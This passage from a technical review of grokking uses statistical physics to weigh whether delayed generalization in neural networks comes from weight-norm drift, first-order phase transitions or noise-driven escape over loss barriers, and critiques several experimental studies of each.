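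The jump is sharp only in a large system, because F grows with size. Suppose the two minima of F differ by 0.01T per neuron. With 100 neurons, the network is only 2.7 times as likely to be in the deeper minimum as in the other, but with 1,000 neurons it is 22,000 times as likely.

At the transition, some copies of the network can be in one state and some in the other (coexistence). A network can also remain in the shallower, metastable minimum, so its state can depend on the direction in which the control parameter changes (hysteresis). Pure water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C, although ice at the same temperature does not melt. A continuous transition has no barrier, so none of these effects occurs.

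### A network reduced to one number

A deep linear network passes its input through several weight matrices in sequence, with no activation function between them. In the simplest case, each layer has one weight, and the network multiplies its input by the product s of its L weights. Suppose the correct value of s is 1. For a given s, V is smallest when all the weights are equal, so each weight is s^(1/L) and V = L · s^(2/L). With a penalty of (β/2) · V, the regularized loss is

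E(s) = (s − 1)²/2 + (βL/2) · s^(2/L)

Under plain gradient descent, β equals the decay coefficient λ. This example has no noise, so E replaces the free energy. The order parameter is s, and at s = 0 the network has learned nothing.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for a minimum with s > 0:

1 − s = β · s^(2/L − 1)

With one layer, the best s is 1/(1 + β), which falls smoothly as β grows and never reaches zero. With two layers, the best s is 1 − β up to β = 1 and zero beyond that. Its slope jumps at β = 1 but its value does not, so this transition is continuous.

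With three layers, the condition becomes β = (1 − s) · s^(1/3). The right-hand side has a maximum of 0.472, at s = 0.25, so a non-zero minimum exists only for β below 0.472. The energy at s = 0 is always 0.5. The non-zero minimum has the same energy when β = 0.397 and s = 0.5, so the lowest-energy value of s jumps from 0.5 to 0 as β rises past 0.397.

| β | s at the non-zero minimum | Energy there | Barrier out of s = 0 | Barrier out of the non-zero minimum |
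|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.145 | 0.0005 | 0.356 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.399 | 0.014 | 0.115 |
| 0.397 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.546 | 0.052 | 0.005 |

If we raise β slowly without noise, the network stays in the non-zero minimum past 0.397, until that minimum disappears at 0.472 and s drops from 0.25 to 0. Lowering β again does not bring the network back, because zero is a local minimum for every positive β. Near zero, the penalty is proportional to the square of each layer's weight, while the benefit of a larger product is proportional to the cube of that weight, which is much smaller.

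The barrier to leaving s = 0 is about β³/2 when β is small. At β = 0 the barrier vanishes, and s = 0 is still a stationary point but no longer a minimum. With very weak decay, a network near zero therefore needs hardly any noise to escape, and it may be slow to leave mainly because the slope is so small, as it is near a saddle.

V also jumps at the transition, from about 1.9 to 0. In any network with such a penalty, the lowest regularized loss rises with β at a rate of V/2, so if the slope of that loss changes abruptly, the norm of the best solution jumps. The drift account also links weight decay to a change in V, but that change happens over time within one run, while the jump here appears when we compare fully trained networks at different values of β.

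### Depth and the order of the transition

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022; published in *Physical Review Research* in 2023), Ziyin and Ueda proved that the order of the transition depends on depth in deep linear networks with an L2 penalty and random noise in the hidden layers, such as dropout. Linear regression has no transition, a network with one hidden layer has a continuous one, and a network with two or more hidden layers has a first-order one. They classify each transition by the lowest-order discontinuous derivative of the minimum regularized loss. This minimum loss cannot itself jump at any finite depth.

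The reason is that the penalty and the benefit of learning can grow with different powers of the weights. With two layers, both are quadratic near zero, so the one with the larger coefficient dominates. With more layers, the benefit involves a higher power, so the penalty always dominates near zero. When Ziyin and Ueda replaced the squared norm in the penalty with a high enough power of the norm, the network no longer settled at zero, even under a strong penalty. Zero was still a saddle, however, and the network still took a long time to leave it.

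Networks with tanh activations, which are nearly linear close to zero, showed the same dependence on depth. ReLU networks may behave differently because ReLU has a kink at zero. In linear networks with two hidden layers, the final state also depended on the starting weights. Networks whose weights started with a standard deviation of 0.01 were more likely to get stuck at zero than those that started at 0.3.

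Real data contain more than one pattern. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) calculated the transitions for linear networks with several inputs and outputs in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*. If the main directions of variation in the inputs line up with the patterns in the data, the loss separates into one curve for each pattern. With three or more layers, each pattern then has its own first-order transition, and the network loses the weakest pattern first as β rises. For a pattern of strength c and inputs of unit variance, both critical values of β in the three-layer example are multiplied by c^(4/3).

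Ersoy, Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, likewise found that the weights jump to a different distance from the origin at such a transition. Beyond the critical β, the smaller-norm solution has the lower regularized loss.

These transitions separate a network that has learned a pattern from one that has not. Neither network stores individual training examples, so linking the transitions to grokking requires a further argument.

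### One neuron in equilibrium

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel applied the first-order picture to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They train with Langevin dynamics, in which the weights follow the gradient of the loss, shrink through weight decay and receive random kicks:

dθ/dt = −∇(training loss) − γθ + noise

Here γ is the strength of the decay. After enough time, the probability that the network has a particular set of weights depends only on their training loss and norm. Without data, each weight would have a Gaussian distribution around zero, with a variance that shrinks as γ grows. Weight decay therefore acts as a Gaussian prior on the weights, and training to equilibrium is equivalent to Bayesian inference with that prior.

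In a wide network, Rubin and colleagues can treat each hidden neuron separately and replace all the others by their average effect. Suppose the network has d inputs, N hidden neurons with activation function φ, and training inputs x₁ to xₙ. For a neuron with input weights w, the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a constant, is

S(w) = d · |w|²/(2σ_w²) − (σ_a²/(2N)) · [Σ tᵢ φ(w · xᵢ)]²

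This quantity, which physicists call the action, replaces F/T. The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set the prior variances of the input and output weights. The factor tᵢ is the whole network's remaining error on example i, divided by the noise strength σ².

The first term comes from weight decay and favours w = 0. The second favours neurons whose output matches the remaining error. Since tᵢ depends on all the neurons together, each neuron that learns part of the rule reduces how strongly the second term favours the others doing the same.

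In the first of their two models, a network learns from a "teacher", a function that depends on the input only through its overlap with a fixed vector w*. The order parameter is Φ = w · w*. The theory has three phases:

- In the first phase, S has its only global minimum at Φ = 0. The neurons fluctuate around zero, although they already vary more along the teacher's direction.
- In the mixed phase, the minimum at zero and the minima near Φ = ±1 are equally deep. Some neurons have specialized in the teacher's direction and others have not.
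- In the last phase, only the non-zero minima matter, and all the neurons have specialized.

Rubin and colleagues compare the mixed phase to vapour condensing as its volume shrinks. The first droplets lower the pressure, so the rest of the vapour does not condense at once. In the network, the first specialized neurons reduce the error that favoured specialization. More neurons specialize only as the control parameter changes further.

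Each neuron's weights can take one of two distinct values, but the proportion of neurons at each value can change gradually, so the network's average output need not jump at the transition. Anyone searching for this kind of transition should therefore examine the distribution of neuron weights as well as the test error.

Under Ziyin and Ueda's depth rule, a network with one hidden layer would have a continuous transition, but their theorem covers only linear networks, and both of Rubin and colleagues' models are nonlinear. In their model of modular addition, the activation squares its input, so each neuron's contribution to the output multiplies three weights together, as in the three-layer example above.

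### The cubic teacher

The teacher combines a linear function of w* · x with a smaller cubic one. According to the theory, the mixed phase begins when

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN)

reaches about 30.2, where n is the number of training examples. More data, less noise or a narrower network raises u. With the settings of the main experiment (700 hidden neurons, 3,000 examples and 150 inputs), the threshold corresponds to σ² = 0.18.

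Rubin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 200 networks on 50 random datasets for 360,000 epochs. They repeated the experiment at several sizes, scaling width, number of inputs, amount of data and the other settings together. The transition near σ² = 0.18, where the networks began to learn the cubic part of the teacher, became sharper as the size increased. At lower noise, some neurons had an overlap with the teacher close to 1, as the theory predicts, and the measured distribution was closer to the predicted one in larger networks.

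The experiment supports the theory's description of the neurons, but it locates the transition only roughly. The listed noise levels are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and the networks change somewhere between 0.15 and 0.20.

The specialized neurons also reduce how much data the network needs. An infinitely wide network that does not learn features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, whereas these networks began to learn it with 3,000. They seem to manage this by first learning the teacher's direction from the linear part and then using it for the cubic part.

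### A calculated transition for modular addition

For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues calculated the phases and did not train a network. They represent each neuron's weights as a sum of waves over the numbers from 0 to p − 1. Let Φ be the squared size of the wave at one frequency, assumed to be the same for both of the numbers being added. The action for that frequency, divided by p, is

Φ − gΦ² + (c/3)Φ³

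The first term comes from ordinary weight decay, which favours zero. The second favours a wave that helps with the task, and g grows as the noise falls or the remaining error rises. The third is a sixth-power decay term with strength c, which Rubin and colleagues added. Without it, the expression would fall indefinitely as Φ becomes large.

The curve rises from zero, dips if g is large enough, and then rises again. The two minima are equally deep when g² = 4c/3. As waves appear in some neurons, the error and g both shrink, which keeps the minima nearly equal in depth over a range of noise strengths. For p = 401 and 1,000 hidden neurons, the mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, the network's error falls by about 30%.

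The waves match the solution that Gromov found for this kind of network in 2023. Ordinary training does not include the additional decay term. Rubin and colleagues chose it because it lets them treat each frequency separately, and they report similar qualitative results with a more natural version. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence against a smooth crossover in trained networks, but could not determine the order of the transition.

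### Why equilibrium does not explain the delay

The control parameters in this theory are sample size, noise and network width, not training time. The theory can predict that a network trained on 3,000 examples will contain specialized neurons and that one trained on 1,000 will not, but it cannot predict how many steps the first network takes to develop them.

Some later work overlooks this limitation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two minima in Rubin and colleagues' theory as exchanging stability with increasing training time, but in the theory's equations they do so as the noise or another control parameter changes.

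The theory also removes the difference between training and test error. For the cubic teacher, Rubin and colleagues replace the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. For modular addition, they use the whole addition table as the training set. So neither calculation includes a network that answers its training examples correctly but fails on the rest.

They address this gap with a separate experiment on only 600 examples. They reduced the number of hidden neurons from 2,800 to 1,400 and then 700, and trained 50 networks for seven million epochs. As the width fell, two new minima appeared in the measured action. At a width of 700, the test loss stayed roughly constant or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply.

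Delayed generalization and the new minima therefore occurred in the same networks. This makes a connection plausible, but it does not show that the delay was the time the networks took to cross a barrier. Testing that would require measuring how the delay depends on the strength of the noise.

### Activated escape

Training time enters the first-order account through the wait in a metastable state. If the barrier is high compared with the noise, the average waiting time is approximately

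τ = τ₀ · e^(ΔE/T)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier and τ₀ depends on the shape of the loss around it. Physicists call this Arrhenius scaling. In stochastic gradient descent, the effective strength of the batch noise is roughly proportional to η/B, where B is the batch size. The logarithm of the waiting time should then grow linearly with B/η.

The delay grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier to T, so it is extremely sensitive to the settings. If the barrier is five times T, the exponential factor is about 150. Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves T and raises the factor to about 22,000.

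Ziyin and Ueda trained deep linear networks from zero weights and added Gaussian noise to the training steps. With two or more hidden layers, the loss first rose slowly and then fell steeply, as it would if the weights had to climb over a barrier to escape zero. With one hidden layer, the loss fell from the start.

### Trapping networks on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner tested this idea by trapping three-layer linear networks in metastable states. Their data contained two patterns, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. They first trained a network at β = 0.361, just strong enough to make it lose the weaker pattern, and then lowered β to 0.32. This produced the delay of about 5,500 epochs described earlier. A network trained from random weights at β = 0.32 learned both patterns in about ten epochs.

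They also trained a network at β = 0.43, and it lost both patterns. After they lowered β to 0.32, the network took more than 7,000 epochs to recover the stronger pattern and more than 10,000 to recover both. The learning rate, batch size and β were the same as in the ten-epoch run, so the long delays came from the network's starting state.

To test whether noise drives the escape, Ersoy and Wiesner measured the waiting time at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, averaging over 50 random seeds at each. The logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in B/η, with an R² of 0.991.

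This is the most direct evidence for activated escape in this setting, but it consists of only five points, all at batch size 64. Lowering the learning rate weakens the noise but also slows all other changes in the weights. Varying the batch size at a fixed learning rate would separate these effects better, especially if the waiting time is measured in training steps.

The slope of the line corresponds to an effective barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. With a correct product of 0.8 instead of 1, the three-layer energy above gives a barrier of only about 0.03 at β = 0.32. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this kind of gap to the curvature of the loss in the other directions of the network's 170-dimensional weight space. But in the formula they use, curvature multiplies the waiting time by a constant, which would shift the line without making it steeper. The measured barrier also depends on their estimate of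 T, for which they used the total noise in all directions. If only a small part of this noise pushes the network towards the barrier, they overestimated T and therefore the barrier.

It is also unclear which state had the lower regularized loss. According to the formula of Ladewig and colleagues, adding the weaker pattern lowers a network's regularized loss only if β is below 0.295. At β = 0.32, the two-pattern state is still a local minimum, but its loss is higher than that of the one-pattern state. The networks would then have moved from the state with lower loss to the one with higher loss. Ersoy and Wiesner describe the two-pattern state as the global minimum. That would be true at β = 0.03, the value in the caption of their plot, but the text and the appendix give 0.32.

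### A gap between training and test error

In the experiments with two well-sampled patterns, the training and test errors stayed close together, so the delay did not look like grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner therefore repeated the experiment with only 25 training examples and β = 0.0025, again starting from the one-pattern state. The training error levelled off below the test error. After about 1,500 epochs, the network learned the second pattern, and the test error fell almost to the training error.

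The network never memorized the training examples, because a linear network cannot reproduce the random noise in this task. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that memorization may not be essential to grokking. In modular addition, however, the network memorizes first, and the account needs to explain why it stays in that state for so long.

Noise may not have caused this escape either. The batch size was again 64 and the training set had only 25 examples, so unless the batches repeated examples, every step used the whole set and there was no sampling noise. The barrier was also tiny. For a pattern of strength 0.8, the three-layer energy gives a barrier of about 10⁻⁸ at β = 0.0025, compared with 0.03 at β = 0.32. A network that started slightly outside the small region around the local minimum could have left without noise, much as it would leave a saddle.

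### The direction of the escape

Learning a second pattern raises the weight norm. At β = 0.32, the three-layer energy gives V ≈ 1.9 for the state in which the network is trapped, with only the stronger pattern learned, and V ≈ 3.3 for the state with both patterns. In modular addition with weight decay, by contrast, V falls by about 80% between memorization and generalization.

Activated escape could also lead from a high norm to a low one, since the waiting time depends on the barrier and not on the norm. But the linear experiments do not show that a network that has memorized its training data faces such a barrier. If the memorizing and generalizing solutions fit the training data equally well and the generalizing one has the smaller norm, it has the lower regularized loss at every positive β. Without noise, the two are then not equally favoured at any positive β. The memorizing solution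 can still be metastable, but only if every path out of it first raises the regularized loss.

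## Where the two accounts predict different things

The first-order account makes two claims, one about equilibrium and one about activated escape, and only the second competes directly with the delay law. The equilibrium claim concerns only the final state, so it is compatible with any delay, including none. But the waiting time that Ersoy and Wiesner add does predict a delay.

| Measurement | Drift | First-order transition in equilibrium | Activated escape |
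|---|---|---|---|
| Delay without any noise | Finite | No prediction | Infinite |
| Delay as the learning rate η changes | Proportional to 1/η | No prediction | Logarithm rises roughly linearly with 1/η |
| Delay as the batch size B changes | Roughly constant | No prediction | Logarithm rises linearly with B |
| Delay as the weight decay λ changes | Proportional to 1/λ | No prediction | Depends on how λ changes the barrier |
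| Spread of delays across seeds | Small if the networks start out similar | No prediction | Standard deviation close to the mean |
| Regularized loss between memorization and generalization | Falls throughout | No prediction | Must rise before it falls |
| Final states of large networks near the transition | No jump required | Jump, with both states present | Jump, with both states present |

The entries for activated escape assume that the regularized loss has a single barrier and that training uses plain SGD, for which the noise strength T is proportional to η/B.

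### Training without noise

The two accounts predict different results for full-batch training, which removes batch noise. In the phase transition account, a network needs noise to leave a metastable state. Weight-norm drift would continue without noise because weight decay acts at every step.

Networks do grok under these conditions. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with full-batch AdamW on x + y and x² + y modulo 67, and saw grokking on both tasks. In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, a follow-up from the same group, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) returned to x² + y without dropout or any other source of randomness, so two copies of a network that start from the same weights stay identical throughout training. The networks generalized after about 3,000 epochs, and adding very weak random noise as a probe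 did not visibly change their performance.

The timing fits the drift account as well. With Chan and colleagues' settings of η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the generalization time multiplied by ηλ is about 3. For modular addition, Zhang and colleagues report about 2,000 steps at η = 0.003 and λ = 1, which gives about 6. In Truong and colleagues' full-batch runs from May 2026, the product was between 2.8 and 4.9.

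AdamW can take steps that raise the regularized loss, because it rescales the gradient and averages it over recent steps, so it might cross a low barrier. Plain gradient descent can't do this if the learning rate is small enough, since every step then lowers the regularized loss. Lyu and colleagues' two-layer network grokked modular addition with plain gradient descent. This is probably the most decisive evidence on the question, because activated escape cannot explain a delay in a run that has no noise and never raises the regularized loss.

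Batch noise could still shorten the delay, but there is little evidence that it does. At η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the one-layer transformers of Truong and colleagues grokked after about 1,800 steps with batches of 512, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 steps with the full batch. At η = 0.0001 the noisy runs were slower, taking about 100,000 steps compared with 35,600 for the full-batch runs. The noisy runs also had more training data, which should have made them faster. If noise triggered grokking, removing it should have lengthened the delay enormously at both learning rates.

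*Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes earlier work that reached a similar conclusion for large batches. That work attributed generalization to the amplification of information already in the initial gradient, rather than to a random search by SGD.

### Instabilities that could replace noise

An optimizer can produce sudden, large movements without random noise. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, found such movements in networks trained with Adam and no weight decay. After a network fits its training data, the norm of its last layer grows rapidly. The training loss then spikes, the norm levels off and the hidden features change quickly. This cycle, which they call a slingshot, can repeat many times in one run.

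On modular division, a network fitted the training set by about step 300, but its validation accuracy began to rise only after 100,000 steps. Without explicit regularization, grokking occurred almost only at the onset of a slingshot. A slingshot might therefore carry a network over a barrier even in full-batch training.

The instability seems to come from how Adam rescales gradients. Thilak and colleagues show that a simplified version of Adam's update on a quadratic loss is guaranteed to converge if the curvature is below 2ε/η, where ε is the small constant in the rescaling formula and η is the learning rate. With their values of ε = 10⁻⁸ and η = 0.001, this limit is 0.00002. Above it, a step can overshoot the minimum and leave the weights farther away than before.

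They tested this by raising ε. Larger values gave fewer slingshots and later grokking, and at ε = 10⁻⁵ the network had not generalized after 500,000 steps. But raising ε also slows ordinary learning when gradients are tiny. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, the simplified update is about 500 times smaller at ε = 10⁻⁵ than at ε = 10⁻⁸. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the network failed to generalize because it had no slingshots or because its weights were barely changing.

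Slingshots are a plausible trigger for grokking under Adam without weight decay, but they don't make activated escape a general explanation. Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots with SGD, with or without momentum, while Lyu and colleagues' network grokked with plain gradient descent. In Chan and colleagues' runs with weight decay, the weights moved less and less during the plateau and followed a nearly straight path, with no sign of large jumps. Even if instabilities did carry networks over barriers, their strength depends on ε and the curvature, so there is no reason to expect the logarithm of the delay to be linear in B/η.

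### Batch size, learning rate and weight decay

The most informative scaling test would vary the batch size at fixed η and λ. The delay law has no batch-size term, although the constant κ, which corrects the law for AdamW, might change somewhat with batch size. Activated escape predicts that the delay increases exponentially with batch size.

Nobody appears to have published a sweep over batch size for a task on which networks grok. The minibatch experiments on modular arithmetic by Truong et al., Thilak et al. and Bi et al. all used batches of 512. Ersoy and Wiesner also kept the batch size fixed in their sweep on trapped linear networks.

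Existing learning-rate sweeps on modular addition suggest that any barrier is low. With a batch size B of 512, cutting the learning rate η tenfold made grokking 57 times slower. A barrier equal to the noise temperature T at the higher rate would be 10T at the lower one. The delay would then grow by a factor of e⁹ from the weaker noise and another factor of ten from the smaller steps, or about 80,000 in total. A barrier of about 0.2T at the higher rate would reproduce the measured factor of 57, but it would lengthen the delay at that rate by only about 20%. This estimate is rough because AdamW also rescales the noise, so T may not be proportional to η/B.

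An entropy barrier also requires noise to cross, as a barrier in the loss does. The network does not have to climb, but it has to find a route that occupies very little of the available space, like a narrow door in a large room. *How to explain grokking* (Kozyrev, 2024) models training as Brownian motion and treats the delay as the time to cross such a barrier. Weaker noise slows this search in proportion, whereas it slows the crossing of a loss barrier exponentially. If T is proportional to η/B, the number of steps should grow roughly as B/η², so a tenfold cut in η would make grokking take about 100 times as many steps.

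The measured factor of 57 is between this value and the factor of ten that drift predicts. However, a random search also needs noise, and full-batch networks grok without it, with a delay close to 1/η. Kozyrev also predicts that the delay falls exponentially as the training set grows. This agrees with the steep dependence on data that Power and colleagues found, but in the more detailed model by Liu and colleagues, networks also grok sooner on larger training sets, so the agreement is weak evidence for a bottleneck.

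In the linear networks that Ersoy and Wiesner studied, stronger weight decay raises the barrier out of the trapped state, so it should take longer to escape. But in modular addition, raising the decay strength λ from 0.1 to 1 shortens the delay before grokking by a factor of about 12. Their barrier therefore can't be what delays grokking over this range. A barrier around a memorizing solution might get lower with stronger decay, but nobody seems to have calculated one for a network that groks.

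The simple delay law does not explain the long delays in the runs at λ = 2, so those runs are better candidates for trapping. Repeating them with different batch sizes would be a good test of activated escape.

### The spread between seeds

If a network has the same small chance of escaping at every step, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. Some networks should then escape almost at once and others only after several times the average wait. Drift should give more uniform delays, since every network's weight norm starts at a similar value and shrinks at a similar rate.

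In the ten main runs of Truong and colleagues, T_grok was 1,840 ± 215 steps and the delay was 1,000 ± 186 steps. They label the ± values as standard deviations, and recalculating them from the individual runs gives about the same values. The ± values therefore measure the spread between runs, which is 12% of T_grok and 19% of the delay, and not the much smaller uncertainty of the average.

The delay is a better quantity to compare than T_grok, which includes the time taken to memorize. The shortest recorded delay is 800 steps, but Truong and colleagues recorded accuracy only every 200 steps, so the true value could have been as low as 600. If the delays were exponentially distributed with a mean of 1,000 steps, all ten would exceed 600 steps in only about one experiment in 400.

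The delay could still include a single escape, followed by a fixed time in which the network builds its general solution. But an exponential wait has a mean equal to its standard deviation. Even if the escape caused all the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about 190 steps, the mean wait would be only about 190 steps, or about a fifth of the delay.

Many independent escapes would produce a much narrower spread than a single one. If each neuron switched at a random time and the network generalized once half of them had switched, the standard deviation would be about 45% of the mean delay with ten neurons and about 19% with 60, which matches the measured spread. The small spread is therefore strong evidence against one rare escape in these runs, but weak evidence against many small ones.

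Different seeds also change the initial weights, so the total spread does not isolate the effect of noise. Truong and colleagues' full-batch runs varied by about 20% under identical settings, even without batch noise. A cleaner experiment would copy one network at T_mem and continue training each copy with a different batch order. Activated escape by a single jump predicts that the delays will vary widely among the copies, while drift predicts that they will be nearly equal.

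Chan and colleagues used a similar design. They branched copies from a network after 100 or 1,000 epochs, added a different sequence of weak noise to each copy and measured the correlation between the copies' weights. The correlation stayed close to 1 for a long time, and late in training it fell only slightly. The copies evidently followed almost the same path, as they would under drift. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.00001 per weight, so the result does not show how copies would behave under ordinary batch noise.

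### Looking for a barrier

Zhang and colleagues searched directly for an entropy barrier between memorization and generalization. They define the entropy S as the natural logarithm of the volume of weight space in which a network has a given training loss and test accuracy. An increase of 10 in S means the volume is about 22,000 times larger. At a given training loss, a barrier would appear as a dip in S between the low test accuracy of memorization and the high test accuracy of generalization.

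Ordinary random sampling would almost never visit the rare combinations of loss and accuracy, so they used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics. The sampler moves through weight space and keeps a running estimate of the entropy S for each combination. Every visit raises the estimate at the current combination, and the slope of the estimate pushes the sampler towards combinations it has visited less. Eventually it visits them all about equally, and the estimate gives the differences in entropy between them.

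The experiments used a one-layer transformer on three tasks modulo 67, with half of each table as training data. Sampling ran for 60 million updates on x + y, 80 million on x² + y and 20 million on x³ + xy² + y, and took roughly 100 GPU-hours per million updates. With ordinary training, the transformer groks the first two tasks but does not learn the third.

For the two tasks that grok, Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy between memorization and generalization, and the generalizing region was far larger. At low training loss, the most common test accuracy varied continuously with the loss and was high, well above AdamW's during its plateau. For the third task, the most common networks reached only about 20% test accuracy.

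On another account, grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass and is not a first-order transition. A liquid that cools quickly can solidify before its molecules settle into a stable structure, and they then rearrange very slowly. On this view, training reduces the loss so quickly that the network gets stuck in an uncommon, memorizing arrangement of its parameters, and the small remaining gradients let it relax only slowly towards the common, generalizing ones.

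The absence of an entropy dip is evidence against a simple two-state picture, but it does not exclude a first-order transition, for several reasons:

- **No weight decay.** The landscape includes the training loss but not the penalty on large weights, which creates the barrier in Ersoy and Wiesner's networks. Fixed limits on each layer's weights keep the volume finite instead. With hundreds of thousands of weights, almost all of this volume has a large norm, so the most common networks are not the low-norm ones that weight decay favours.
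- **Only two measured quantities.** Two groups of networks can have similar loss and accuracy but differ greatly in their weights. A barrier between them may then disappear when the sampler combines all networks with the same loss and accuracy.
- **The wrong control parameter.** As ice melts, the proportion of water rises smoothly with the heat added, although it jumps as a function of temperature. Likewise, test accuracy can be a continuous function of training loss and still jump as a function of the noise strength.
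- **A single problem size.** All three tasks used p = 67, so the experiment can't show whether a barrier develops as the system grows. They judged that sampling had converged when the landscape stopped changing noticeably.

A further experiment held the total weight norm at 30 and sampled transformers of three widths. Grokking largely disappeared, and AdamW closely followed the most common networks. At this fixed norm, the sampler did not reach states with severe memorization. The result fits the drift account, in which delayed generalization requires weights large enough to support memorization.

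Zhang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, which uses the same sampling idea without access to test data. It learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps, with almost no gap between training and test accuracy, while the norm rose to about 175. This shows that a noisy search can quickly find general solutions with large weights, which contradicts the claim that generalization requires a low norm. It does not explain what delays generalization under AdamW, which follows a very different path. WanD is also sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization. In a later comparison, Zhang and colleagues combined it with AdamW in proportions that depended on the current test accuracy, so its speed there is not a fair measure of an optimizer that uses only training data.

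*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) complicates the idea that networks relax towards larger volumes. In networks trained on about 30–33% of a modular arithmetic table, the measured solution volumes fell steadily throughout grokking. The idea and this result could both be correct if generalizing solutions occupy more space in total but the region around each one is smaller. Shrinking weights may also contribute to the fall, because scaling down every weight in a region reduces its volume.

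### Whether the slow phase is glassy

Chan and colleagues tested the comparison with glass by following the weights during training. In 20 runs of 10,000 epochs, they measured how far the weights moved in 20 epochs. This distance fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs and kept falling. To describe the shape of the path, they compared the length of the path Δs with the straight-line distance ΔR between its ends:

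ΔR² ∝ (Δs)^α, with path dimension D = 2/α

A straight path has D = 1, and a random walk has D = 2. After memorization, D fell to about 1 and stayed there until after the networks had generalized.

Chan and colleagues also found a form of ageing, a typical property of glass. Copies branched later in training stayed similar for much longer than copies branched at the start, which soon diverged. They interpret the slow movement, the narrow path and the ageing together as evidence that the networks are stuck in a glass-like state.

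But smooth drift would produce much the same pattern. A network that moves slowly down a valley follows a nearly straight path, and weak noise barely separates copies of the network if the sides of the valley push them back. The path dimension is also 1 in a noise-free run, as they point out. With weak noise, it rises above 1 only when the noise is no longer small compared with the network's ordinary movement. This may explain why D increased after generalization, when the weights had almost stopped moving.

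Chan and colleagues' intervention is more informative. It resembles a method used in glass simulations, where researchers sometimes exchange particles to help the system rearrange. Whenever a layer's path dimension fell below 1.1, they exchanged randomly chosen weights within that layer, moving about 2% of the weights each time. They cancelled an exchange only if it raised the training loss above its value at the start of training. Networks trained with Adam and these exchanges generalized after about 650 epochs, compared with 3,000 for AdamW.

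An exchange moves weights between connections without changing the layer's norm. Generalization therefore sped up without the exchanges directly reducing the norm, although Adam could still change it between exchanges. The simple delay law has no term for this effect. The speedup doesn't show that a barrier exists either, since an exchange can destroy much of what the network has memorized and make it learn again. A network that repeatedly loses 2% of its connections may simply favour solutions that survive such damage.

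Adding strong random noise to Adam also led to earlier generalization than Adam alone. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, about the size of a full Adam step at the learning rate used. Over 1,000 steps, noise alone would move a weight by about 0.3, more than enough to rearrange the network. So strong noise can speed up grokking, but this does not imply that a network needs noise to grok. Distinguishing escape over a barrier from a wider random search would require measuring the delay at many noise strengths. An exponential dependence of the delay on 1/T would support a barrier.

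### The final state near the critical training fraction

Bi and colleagues tested the equilibrium claim by varying the fraction of the addition table available for training. They trained a two-layer transformer for up to 40,000 steps, with 50 seeds in each condition. The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80. The second covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. They treated the prime p as the system size and kept the network the same.

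To compute their order parameter m, they take the network's internal activations on unseen examples, divide the variation along the five strongest directions by the variation along all the others, and take the logarithm of the result. When the network forms an orderly representation, a few directions account for most of the variation and m rises. They averaged m over the last 40 checkpoints of each run, so it describes the state after training and contains no information about the grokking delay.

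The change in m became steeper as p increased. To locate it, they calculated a quantity called the Binder cumulant from the 50 seeds:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote an average over seeds. Near a transition, plots of U against the training fraction should cross at about the same point for all system sizes. They crossed near a fraction of 0.39 in the first sweep and 0.42 in the second, where the crossings were closer together. Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results, with slightly different critical fractions.

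They then tested how the peak variation of m between seeds changes with p. It should grow as a power of p at a transition, but eventually level off at a smooth crossover. They compared the two fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The power law was better by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. If the second comparison used one peak for each of the six primes, the power law's squared errors were about a sixteenth of the other fit's.

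This is substantial evidence against the crossover Bi and colleagues tested, in which the peak follows 1 − e^(−bp), where b is a fitted constant. Under that formula, the peak grows at most in proportion to p. A crossover whose peak first grows quickly and levels off only at larger primes could fit better, and the primes in the second sweep differ by less than a factor of three. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they ruled out only a simple alternative.

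The evidence on the order of the transition is mixed. A first-order transition should produce two groups of networks near the critical fraction, which can make the minimum of U negative. In the first sweep, this minimum extrapolated to about zero (± 0.16) at infinite p, which suggested a continuous transition. In the second, it was negative for the two largest primes and extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11, but the values of m across seeds had one peak rather than two.

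If a fraction q of the networks has m = 1 and the rest have m = 0, then U = 1 − 1/(3q), which is negative when q is below one third and equals −0.67 when q is one fifth. But U can also be negative when the distribution of m has one peak and a few extreme values. U also changes if we add a constant to m, and the zero point of this order parameter has no special meaning, since it is just where the five strongest directions contain half the variation.

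The search for two peaks may also have missed a small group of networks. One of the two methods required a clear gap with similar numbers of networks on each side, but U becomes strongly negative when the ordered group is small. The other method smooths the distribution, which can merge peaks with only 50 seeds. Bi and colleagues therefore reasonably leave the order of the transition unresolved.

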